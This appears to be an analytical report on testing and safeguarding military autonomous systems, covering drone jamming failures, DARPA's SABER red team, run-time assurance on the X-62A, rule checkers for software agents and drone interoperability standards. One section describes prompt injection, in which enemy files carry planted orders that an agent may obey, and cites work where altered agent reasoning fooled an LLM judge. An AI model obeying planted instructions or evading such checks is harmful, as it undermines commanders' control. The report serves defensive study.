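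Switchblade is an American drone that flies into its target and explodes. The smaller Switchblade 300 costs $60,000 to $80,000, and the larger 600 costs $100,000 to $175,000. The United States sent 700 Switchblades to Ukraine. The National Interest's *Switchblade* dates the first report of their use there to May 2022 and says Ukraine used them less as Russian air defence and electronic warfare improved. Both models struggled against jamming and spoofing, according to DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025), which relays reporting by The Economist.

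Steckler says limitations in the drone's initial testing left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. This is plausible, but Steckler does not identify the tests. The passage also ties the problem to Replicator, a Pentagon drone programme, although Replicator began in 2023, when Switchblades were already in use in Ukraine. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, rejects the whole account. *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024), published by the company, maintains that thousands of its drones, including Switchblades, were completing missions there "in the most demanding electronic warfare conditions". AeroVironment has an obvious interest in that view, but some critics may have interests of their own, since one of those quoted by DroneXL develops Ukrainian drones.

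Skydio's X2, another American drone, shows more clearly how such a gap can arise. The company told CSIS that it had designed the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were based on conditions in places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. The drone therefore used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. The X2 could have passed every test against those requirements, and more trials under the same conditions would not have revealed the problem. Avižienis and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the specification.

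In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tested drones from four companies, including AeroVironment, against jamming for four days in Alaska. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* explains that officials wanted to see whether the drones could find, follow and hit targets with their navigation and communications disrupted. One drone missed and hit a hill, while another overshot and burned, according to DroneXL's *US drones stumble in Alaska* (2025). Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said the results were "not what I would have hoped for". The trial was still useful because it exposed the failures before the planned bulk purchase.

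Such trials are hard to arrange. Emeneker began scouting for a site the previous summer, and told C4ISRNET that the best place in the world to test was Ukraine (*Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, 2025). DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has called for investment in outdoor ranges for equipment that depends on radio signals, but its civilian staff has shrunk from 106 to 30. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this left gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

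### False reports and planted instructions

A staff agent is software that chooses its own sources, and anyone who can place text in one of them may influence it.

The text may be a false report. If the network agent finds a maintenance notice announcing a nightly backup, it may stop investigating the nightly transfers, a mistake a person could also make. The text may also be an instruction, an attack researchers call prompt injection. The model has learned to follow instructions, and because its goal and the retrieved documents reach it in a single text, it cannot always tell its commander's words from a sentence in a document. An agent might therefore obey an order addressed to it in an enemy file, whereas a human analyst would usually report such an order.

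Prompt injection can be harder to notice than jamming. VGI-9 shows the pilot a signal-to-noise reading that drops sharply when a jammer is near, but an agent that has accepted planted text may still produce a well-argued report. If several agents read the same source, they can fail together, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right.

Deliberate attack also undermines the formula for clean trials, which assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of what the agent will meet in service, because an attacker looks for cases that the testers missed. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a planted text works once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent, an adversary who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success, which is pass@k applied to the attacker. An agent that resists 99% of attacks may still be easy to defeat unless somebody notices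 the failed attempts and blocks their source.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, judge in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the technical robustness of agents lags behind their adoption. They describe the security risks of the agents' designs, and of the protocols that connect them to tools, as still under investigation. This is an expert assessment and is not based on a measured rate of successful attacks. They also identify a problem that can arise without enemy interference. Many cyber-defence agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks. These agents choose quick countermeasures well but struggle on networks arranged differently from those they trained on.

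### How DARPA plans to test AI under attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to measure such weaknesses in vehicles. Its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER, is building a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weak points. Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cautions that most demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where the attackers had full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. The attacks may work less well in the field, or an enemy may combine them with jamming and do more damage. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

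The programme lasts 24 months. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, set out the plan in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeats the process with drones. Bastian argues that earlier work focused too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process.

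In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million SABER contract. If the 24 months began around then, the drone exercises would end in late 2027. Their results will have little bearing on staff agents because, according to Bastian, SABER covers the older kind of machine learning used in vehicles, while industry concentrates its own red-teaming on language models.

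### Defences and their costs

One defence is to combine several kinds of sensor, since an inflatable tank may look real on camera but lack the heat of an engine. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the readings. Suppose that a camera and a heat sensor each recognise 90% of real tanks and mistake 20% of decoys for tanks, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting a tank | Real tanks reported | Decoys reported |
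|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 20% |
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 36% |

With four decoys for every tank, requiring sensors to agree raises the share of reported tanks that are real from 53% to about 84%, but the drone misses nearly twice as many real ones. It also lets the enemy hide a tank by fooling just one sensor. The sensors' errors are seldom fully independent, since one smokescreen can hide a tank from several sensors at once. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the red team to consider effects on more than one sensor. SABER's vehicles carry cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while its drones carry colour and thermal cameras. Each extra sensor also adds weight, drains the battery and gives the small onboard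 computer more to process, which the cheapest drones are least able to handle.

For software agents, the counterpart is to check sources. The agent can record where each claim came from and act on it only after a second source confirms it. The sources must be independent, because two reports may repeat the same planted message. Checking also takes time, and speed is much of the reason for using agents. Always requiring confirmation would also keep the agent from acting on a true warning that only one source has noticed. Checking is less effective against planted instructions, because the agent has to read a text before it can assess it. A separate monitor can add protection by enforcing limits on what the agent may do afterwards.

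Developers can also train an agent not to act when its confidence is low. Suppose a drone's software reports 100 tanks, of which 80 are real. It has high confidence in 50 of those reports, and 48 of them are correct. If the drone acts only on those 50, its error rate falls from 20% to 4%, but it leaves out 32 real tanks. The method works only if the agent's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this has improved only unevenly. Convincing decoys make the method less reliable because they lead the agent to make errors with high confidence.

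Holding back also causes more problems in some settings than in others. A network agent can pass a doubtful case to the watch officer, who then has one more alert to review. A drone with a jammed link cannot refer the case to anyone, so it must turn back or keep searching until its battery runs low. An enemy who learns that the drone will not attack doubtful targets can easily protect real tanks by making everything nearby look doubtful. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, accept that no test fully covers what a clever opponent might do, and want designs that engineers can change quickly when the enemy does something new.

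## Limits enforced while the agent is running

After a quick redesign, engineers may learn little about the new version from tests of the old one. They can avoid part of this problem with run-time assurance, a method that doesn't rely on the vehicle's complex software for safety. That software is in charge most of the time, but a much simpler program between it and the controls takes over before the vehicle leaves safe limits.

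American F-16 fighters carry such a system to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with this incident. In this example, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller, whose behaviour nobody can fully verify.

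### From command to override

The aviation standard F3269 sets out the parts of such a system. Its current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). In a version that simulates the backup during flight, the parts work together as follows:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data and discards invalid values.
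3. The monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle, then simulates the backup controller from that point.
4. If the backup could still keep the vehicle within its limits, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.
5. Once a release condition holds, the monitor returns control to the complex controller.

The third step guarantees that a working backup is always available. The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup works, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state. Checking only whether the vehicle is within its limits now isn't enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

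The backup must also end in a safe state. A quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly a circle in clear airspace. The F-16 has one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

Returning control too early can cause the vehicle to alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out its moving parts. Auto GCAS therefore holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems return control after a fixed time or when a person resets them.

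Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues cite 1995 work on it by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted industrial computer systems that could change and stay dependable. ASTM first approved F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017, and Hobbs and colleagues describe that edition as based on Simplex. The 2021 edition also allows filters that adjust a command gradually instead of switching controllers.

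This approach appeals to armed forces mainly because the safety proof does not depend on how the complex controller works. ASTM intends the 2021 edition of F3269 to let developers upgrade that controller after certification with few changes to the approval. An agent that retrains after every mistake could keep the same monitor, but its developers would still need to retest how well it does its job. F3269 is a civil standard and sets no pass mark, so designers must choose the limits and an acceptable rate of false alarms themselves.

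### Stopping before a line

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s toward a line that it must not cross. The monitor, switch and motors take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the drone then brakes at 4 m/s². The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

The monitor must therefore trigger the backup no later than 60 metres before the line. In ASTM's terms, the line is the predefined bound and the 60-metre mark is the trigger threshold. The threshold depends on the drone's speed. At 10 m/s, it is only 17.5 metres before the line.

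The calculation is simple enough to check by hand, but it depends on accurate inputs. The table shows what happens if one input is wrong and the monitor still triggers at 60 metres.

| Actual conditions | Distance needed | Speed when crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 60 m | Stops at the line |
| Delay of 1 second | 70 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Braking of only 3 m/s², for example with a heavier load | 77 m | 10 m/s |
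| True speed of 25 m/s, with a sensor reading of 20 m/s | 91 m | 15.7 m/s |

Designers add a margin for such errors. A threshold of 87 metres would cover the longer delay and the weaker braking together, but the drone could then not fly at full speed in the last 87 metres. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

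The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Machine-learning agents flew it between December 2022 and September 2023 in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (DefenseScoop, 2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 5,000 per flight.

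Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time. The aircraft also has automatic safety trips. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test, classifies these trips as a form of run-time assurance that switches controllers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the trips let a team revise an agent using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours.

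The agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers that distance in just over a second, so a safety pilot would have had little time to react. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA did not say who won. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

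The flights showed that a team can fly and rapidly revise a learned controller in a real fighter when independent safeguards are in place. They are much weaker evidence of the agents' own reliability. The software kept changing, but even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, completing them without a failure would show only that reliability was at least about 87%, at 95% confidence.

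DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024. That September another team flew the X-62A with a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human flew the aircraft in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a safety filter with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

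These flights left out some of the difficulties of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. It names DARPA's AIR programme as the next step, which is planned to involve several agents fighting with incomplete information in changing conditions.

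### When the radio link fails

A drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. The monitor can treat a lost link like any other limit by measuring the time since the last valid message and triggering a backup action when that time exceeds a set threshold. The backup action may be to circle, land, return to base or continue within limits that the operator set before launch.

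The time a drone spends waiting for a lost link to return must leave enough battery for the flight home. Suppose a drone is 8 km from base when its link fails, with ten minutes of battery left, and must keep one minute in reserve. At 20 m/s the return takes 400 seconds, so the drone can wait 140 seconds. A headwind that cuts its ground speed to 15 m/s lengthens the return to 533 seconds and leaves only about 7 seconds to wait. A fixed two-minute wait, although safe in calm air, would cause the drone to run out of battery before reaching base in this headwind.

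In war, each backup has its own risks. An enemy who jams the radio link may also jam satellite navigation, so the drone may be unable to find its base. If it does return, it may lead the enemy to its operator. Circling drains the battery and makes the drone an easy target.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. If it has no communications link, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement. The directive exempts cyber weapons from this rule, so it does not limit agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE.

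### Rules for software agents

For a software agent, the counterpart of the switch sits where the orchestrator turns the model's text into a tool call, such as an order to block a particular address. Richard and colleagues describe rule languages for this point, in which testers write precise rules and a checker blocks any call that breaks them. The rules can also require authorisation for whole classes of action. An invented set for the network agent might look like this:

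| Proposed action | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read a firewall log | Allowed | The call runs |
| Block an outside address | Allowed for up to one hour | The call runs, and the block then expires |
| Block an internal server | The watch officer must authorise it | The call waits |
| Delete an audit log | Forbidden | The checker refuses the call |

When the agent tries to block a server, the checker compares the tool's name and the server's address with a list. It does not use the agent's reasons, so a planted instruction that misleads the agent does not change the rule. In one design that Richard and colleagues describe, developers formally verify the policy before deployment, so each action requires only a quick comparison.

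This protection covers only actions the checker can recognise. If the agent also has a general tool for running scripts, it could cut off the server by changing a routing table, which a rule about firewall blocks would miss. Narrow tools with few settings make the rules much easier to enforce. Richard and colleagues add that researchers have tested these methods in only a narrow range of operating conditions.

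Some requirements apply to a whole run, such as finishing an investigation within an hour. A checker cannot force the agent to finish. For such cases, Richard and colleagues describe behavioural contracts, which state the conditions that must hold before and after a task and the minimum probability that the agent will meet them. An agent that meets them 99% of the time still has an 87% chance of at least one breach in 200 independent runs.

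### Lines and intentions

A monitor can check the rule "Do not cross this line" because the line has coordinates and the drone has a measured position and speed. The monitor calculates one distance and compares it with another.

"Follow the commander's intent" has no such measure. Suppose the commander tells the network agent to stop data theft without disrupting supply, and the agent finds that the stolen data is leaving through the depot's server. Blocking the server would stop the theft but also delay tonight's ammunition requests. The right choice depends on what the data is worth, how urgent the requests are and what the commander would accept. A monitor that could weigh all this would need much the same judgement as the agent and be just as hard to verify.

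A second language model could act as the judge, but an enemy may be able to manipulate it too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend formal checks for limits on the mission, because a goal stated in ordinary language is not specific enough to prove formally.

Parts of an intention can still be expressed as limits. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car required checkpoints, forbidden zones and a fuel budget, then inserted faulty commands into its route planning. They ran each type of monitor 108 times.

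| Monitor | Missions completed | Average number of fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

The ordinary Simplex monitor did not help because a car can skip a checkpoint without any risk of collision. Checking the mission rules against the current state led to constant interventions, often after the mission was already in trouble. The look-ahead monitor could reject a command while the car still had time to recover.

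The size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. Tsai and Hariri designed both the faults and the winning monitor, and their runs reused three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so the results are probably less certain than the stated margin of about nine percentage points. Even the best monitor failed in more than a quarter of missions.

### Bad data, missing fallbacks and constant overrides

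A monitor that uses the same faulty sensors as the agent can make the same mistake. If spoofing shifts the drone's calculated position by 100 metres, the monitor and the backup may work as designed and the drone still stop 100 metres beyond the line. Similarly, if the network agent's checker looks up essential servers in the inventory that wrongly lists the depot's server as retired, the agent and the checker will both approve the block.

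ASTM addresses this by checking the data for consistency before the monitor uses it. A position that jumps 100 metres in one second cannot be right for a drone flying at 20 m/s. An enemy could instead shift the reported position by half a metre per second, which would add up to 100 metres in 200 seconds and might never look abnormal. Detecting this requires a separate source, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored images. ASTM allows several monitors with different methods and inputs, plus an arbitrator that resolves their disagreements. For the network agent, live traffic could show that a supposedly retired server is still in use.

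Designers must still decide what the system should do when data fails a consistency check. Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Flying without that protection is reasonable with an alert pilot on board, but a drone under AI control would then depend entirely on the controller that nobody could verify.

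Combat may also leave no safe fallback. ASTM requires designers to identify the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a backup can handle it, and to limit the system's use to those conditions. They can inform the operating envelope that a programme declares for approval, but an enemy can push a drone outside them. Circling may be safe on a test range but bring the drone within reach of air defences in combat. For the network agent, doing nothing lets the theft continue, while disconnecting the server stops supply.

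Designers can provide several backups and rank them by risk. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs far more and takes longer to build. Neither approach helps when every option is bad, so commanders have to decide before the mission which loss they would rather accept.

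Frequent overrides can make the mission fail even when each one is safe. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in one check per thousand, with independent errors, it will interrupt the drone about every 100 seconds. An enemy who learns what triggers the backup can also cause interruptions, for example by flying cheap drones into its path.

Designers usually limit needless interventions by having the system act as late as safety allows. To set the timing for Auto GCAS, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers did not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller margins, which protects them less. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make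 pilots switch the system off.

Intervening later reduces false alarms but cannot make up for a poor agent. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex controller. If an agent triggers the backup every few minutes, the vehicle spends much of its time circling or flying home.

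## Shared standards for connecting uncrewed vehicles

Even a reliable drone is useless to a neighboring unit whose control station cannot send it commands. Armed forces buy uncrewed vehicles from many companies, and each company finds it easiest to build a station that works only with its own product. Connecting six kinds of station to eight kinds of drone, pair by pair, takes 48 pieces of translation software. With a common interface, each kind of station and drone needs only one adapter, for a total of 14.

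### One order, four layers

Suppose an operator at one company's station orders another company's drone to search an area and report vehicles. The order first needs a working link, so the two radios must use the same frequencies, signal coding and encryption keys. If the drone still holds yesterday's key, it receives only noise. Friendly equipment can also break the link through interference. Steckler describes frequency interference as rife along the Ukrainian front, where hundreds of systems operate at once.

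The second layer is the message format. If the station describes the area as a list of corners but the drone accepts only a centre and a radius, the drone cannot use the order, even though every bit arrived intact.

Shared meaning is the third layer. Suppose the order sets an altitude of 500 metres over ground that lies 400 metres above sea level. If the station's designers meant height above the ground and the drone's designers meant height above sea level, the drone flies 100 metres above the enemy instead of 500. The word "vehicles" is equally ambiguous, since one company's software may count parked civilian cars and another's may not. Ryan McLean, an Air Force Reserve major who led the Maven programme as it spread to the combatant commands, proposes a remedy in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He recommends an ontology, a shared vocabulary and set of rules that lets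 software work out that a radar track, a satellite image and an intercepted signal all refer to the same ship.

The last layer is compatible behaviour. The drone may interpret the order correctly but still search in a spiral from the centre while a second drone sweeps the same area in strips at the same height. It may report every vehicle on every pass, so three passes over 12 trucks produce 36 reports. Or it may lose its link and fly home through airspace that the artillery is using.

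Failures get harder to notice from one layer to the next. A broken link stops messages from arriving, and a bad format usually produces an error message, but a misunderstood word produces a report that looks normal. Software agents that pass work to each other in ordinary language have even less protection, because their messages have no fixed format.

### From the station to the drone

STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for controlling drones from a common station. NATO ratified it in 2002, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. The current edition is NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017). The standard sets five levels of access for stations that don't belong to the drone's unit.

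| Level | What the other station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly, through another system |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Also fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it |

The station sends standard messages, and a translator called the vehicle-specific module turns them into the drone's own commands, so the maker can leave the rest of the drone's software unchanged. For the search order, a station with level 4 access could send a route that covers the area and point the camera along it.

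NATO warns in the third edition that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The agreement does not cover operators' skill or the concept of operations, which is the plan for who uses the drone and how. Member states agree to adopt it "in whole or in part", so two compliant countries may have adopted different parts. A newer agreement, STANAG 4817, covers uncrewed systems in all domains, from high-level command down to the vehicle's ground station, according to the defence publication Janes.

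The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) divides the software on uncrewed ships and submarines into services, such as manoeuvring and managing sensors, and defines the messages between them. The Navy can then replace the software that plans a search without rewriting the software that steers the vessel.

The US Air Force's standard for messages between aircraft, sensors and command posts is the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), which began as a standard for drones. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) dates the current version, 2.5, to 22 January. UCI defines the messages and the order in which systems exchange them, but not the hardware, the encoding or the means of transport. This makes it easier to adopt new radios and computers, but one compliant system may send a message as text while another expects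 compressed binary data. Programmes can also choose to adopt just the messages they need, so a drone built for strikes might lack the message for reporting vehicles.

A companion standard, the U.S. Air Force's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, covers the equipment inside an aircraft. It has absorbed an older standard, Open Mission Systems, which divides a mission system into "Units of Replaceability". A unit can be a radar or a piece of software, and the Air Force should be able to replace either without redesigning what surrounds it.

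### Separating the pilot from the aircraft

These standards govern how an order reaches the aircraft. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) determines which company's software acts on that order by separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy, but a different company may supply the mission autonomy. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that develops tactics for these aircraft, described mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat".

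If a fighter pilot ordered an uncrewed wingman to search an area, the mission software would choose the search pattern, aim the sensors and send the flight software a requested heading and altitude. The flight software would move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within its safe limits. A consortium that includes the Air Force wrote the interfaces between the two, along with reference code and a development kit, as Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains. In July 2026 the Air Force published the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) for any company to read.

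The split resembles run-time assurance because engineers can approve the safety-critical side once and change the other side often. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promises rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". But airworthiness covers only safe flight, and a new mission program can fly the aircraft safely while searching the wrong area.

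### What flew in 2025 and 2026

The first aircraft built around A-GRA are two uncrewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. They belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is meant to give crewed fighters robotic wingmen. Anduril reached semi-autonomous flight in the autumn of 2025, 556 days after the Air Force chose it in April 2024, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). Other companies' software followed within months. The last aircraft in the table is a Northrop Grumman test aircraft outside the programme's first batch.

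| Aircraft | Mission software | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A | Collins Aerospace's Sidekick | It carried out commands from an operator on the ground for over four hours |
| YFQ-44A | Shield AI's Hivemind, then Anduril's Lattice | Both completed the same test points in one flight |
| Model 437 | Hivemind, then Northrop's Prism | Hivemind flew patrol and engagement manoeuvres, then gave way to Prism |

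Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* dates the YFQ-44A flight to 24 February 2026. The aircraft took off and flew by itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over. Lattice then repeated Hivemind's tests before the aircraft landed. Only the mission software changed in the air, not the flight software.

The flight showed that one aircraft can run two companies' programs and switch between them safely. It is weaker evidence that a switch is quick to prepare, because Anduril presumably loaded and checked both programs before takeoff. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* promises that software can move between types of aircraft "in hours rather than months". Installing one program unchanged on the other company's fighter and timing the work would test this directly.

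The public record does not show Hivemind flying General Atomics' YFQ-42A fighter outside simulation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Shield AI's Ben Bradley said that the Air Force had paired the company with Anduril for flights. He said Hivemind had flown the General Atomics fighter in simulation and had also flown the MQ-20, the older General Atomics aircraft on which the YFQ-42A was based. The Air Force's A-GRA page summarises the article as showing that Sidekick and Hivemind have both flown aircraft from both companies. By Bradley's account, this is true of Hivemind only if the MQ-20 counts.

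Completing a test point is also weak evidence of how well a program fights or how two programs behave together. In each of these flights the software controlled a single aircraft, so none tested whether a wingman with Sidekick and one with Hivemind would divide a search area sensibly. Each fighter has since fired a missile at a digital target, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both were due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, but that the Air Force will release only limited details.

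The Air Force has begun to buy aircraft and software separately. In June it gave production contracts to both aircraft makers and put six companies in a pool for mission software. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists Anduril, Collins and Shield AI as the three companies the service is paying to compete first. The Air Force plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027, but it can buy licences from any of the six for six years. It will pay the full fee only if the software meets operators' needs.

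This arrangement has a weakness, because both aircraft makers integrate the mission software for their own aircraft and also sell mission software. Anduril therefore has to make its competitors' programs work well on the YFQ-44A. In February the Air Force was not considering Anduril's own program, Lattice, for the first batch of aircraft, but by June it was paying for Lattice. The rules evidently let a new competitor in, though that competitor was also the maker of one of the aircraft.

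Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead* that as many as six aircraft designs might advance in the programme's next round. If all six did, six software companies and eight aircraft would make 48 combinations. A common interface saves companies from writing 48 adapters, but testers may still have to check how each combination behaves.

### Apaches that left their Shadows behind

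The US Army had a working link between its Apache attack helicopters and RQ-7 Shadow drones for a decade, but units chose not to use it. Starting in 2014, the Army put both aircraft under one command. Textron, the Shadow's manufacturer, had designed the drone to work with the Apache, and an Apache pilot could take control of it. The Shadow was supposed to find and mark targets while the helicopter stayed behind cover.

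Steckler, a former Army aviation officer whose squadron flew the pairing, explains why it failed. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, so it was often not there when the helicopters needed it. The cockpit was poorly integrated with the drone, and busy crews had to turn away from their own sensors to deal with technical problems. Units began to deploy without their Shadows, and one company commander said they had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft available.

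The same kind of pairing had worked in Iraq in 2006, when an Army task force teamed drones with Apaches. Its brigade commander recalled that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%, though there was little comparison between similar missions. The task force kept changing its equipment and assigned each aircraft according to the mission, whereas the later programme fitted the ageing Shadow drone into the helicopters' existing way of fighting. One former operator said that infantry units, which had used the Shadow simply to watch an area, valued it, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

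The Shadow would score well on NATO's scale because a pilot in another aircraft could control it. The scale does not measure whether the drone can launch in time or whether the pilot is free to operate it. The Army was also slow to notice that its crews had stopped using the drone. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, after it had announced the programme's end. Steckler's account rests on personal experience and a few interviews, but if the pairing was helping the units, it is hard to explain why they left the drones at home.

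### Should the buyer dictate the interface?

In 2016, the US Congress required major weapon programmes approved from 2019 onward to use a modular open systems approach as far as practicable. This means making systems from separable parts, with interfaces that other companies can build to. A directive from the three military departments extends the approach to all new acquisition programmes, as McLean notes. Two systems can follow these rules and still be incompatible, because their interfaces can differ. A-GRA goes further, since every company in the mission software pool must comply with the same architecture throughout its contract.

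The main argument for such a mandate is that it lets the buyer replace a part that performs poorly. When one company owns the interface, only that company can upgrade the aircraft, and it can set the price and timetable. Dennis D'Angelo, the executive director of the Air Force's acquisition centre, said when A-GRA came out that the service can "no longer afford to buy closed, proprietary platforms". The mandate protects the buyer only for parts that connect through the shared interface. If competing mission programs all ran on one company's AI model, the Air Force could change the program and still depend on that company.

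Critics of mandates worry that a standard will preserve the ideas of the year it was written. STANAG 4586's third edition had messages for cameras, one type of radar, radio relays and stores such as weapons, with other payloads to be added as nations defined them. Until the next edition, the maker of a new sensor had to wait or use private messages that other stations could not read. The current edition is nine years old. Frequent revision avoids this, but a fleet of a thousand aircraft will run a mix of versions while it is being updated. The Air Force promises that new versions of UCI will work with older ones only "where possible".

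A mandate can also favour large companies. Steckler gives the example of SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees and whose LUCAS attack drone was in combat less than a year after the company won its contract. If a standard took five engineers a year to implement, it would occupy a third of such a firm's staff but a tiny share of Lockheed Martin's. The military could then miss out on drones developed this quickly, though the example does not show that a standard has actually held a firm back.

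Much of the burden comes from how governments publish standards. McLean writes that the specifications are scattered across separate networks, that many exist only as PDF files, and that developers often need an official sponsor to see them. A Pentagon specification called the Open Mission Network Interface spread widely because its owners published it as code. The Air Force has addressed part of McLean's complaint by putting UCI online in machine-readable form, although its page still listed even the simplest example program as coming later.

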